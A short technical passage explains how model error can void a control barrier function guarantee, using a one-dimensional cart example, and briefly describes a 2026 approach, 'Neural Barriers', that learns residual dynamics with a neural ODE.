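Model error can invalidate a barrier guarantee, just as it can a Lyapunov guarantee. Suppose a cart is modeled by dq/dt = u and must stay below q = 1. With h = 1 − q and α = 1, the barrier condition allows any speed up to 1 − q. If the real cart moves 0.1 faster than commanded, a controller that uses the full allowance drives it past the limit toward q = 1.1. Reducing the allowed speed by 0.1 restores the guarantee, but choosing that reduction again requires a bound on the error.

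*Neural Barriers* (2026) aims to reduce the model's error by adding a neural ODE to a conventional model, so that the network learns only what the conventional model misses. The controller then uses the combined model in its barrier conditions while the system is running. The required margin depends on the error that remains after learning.
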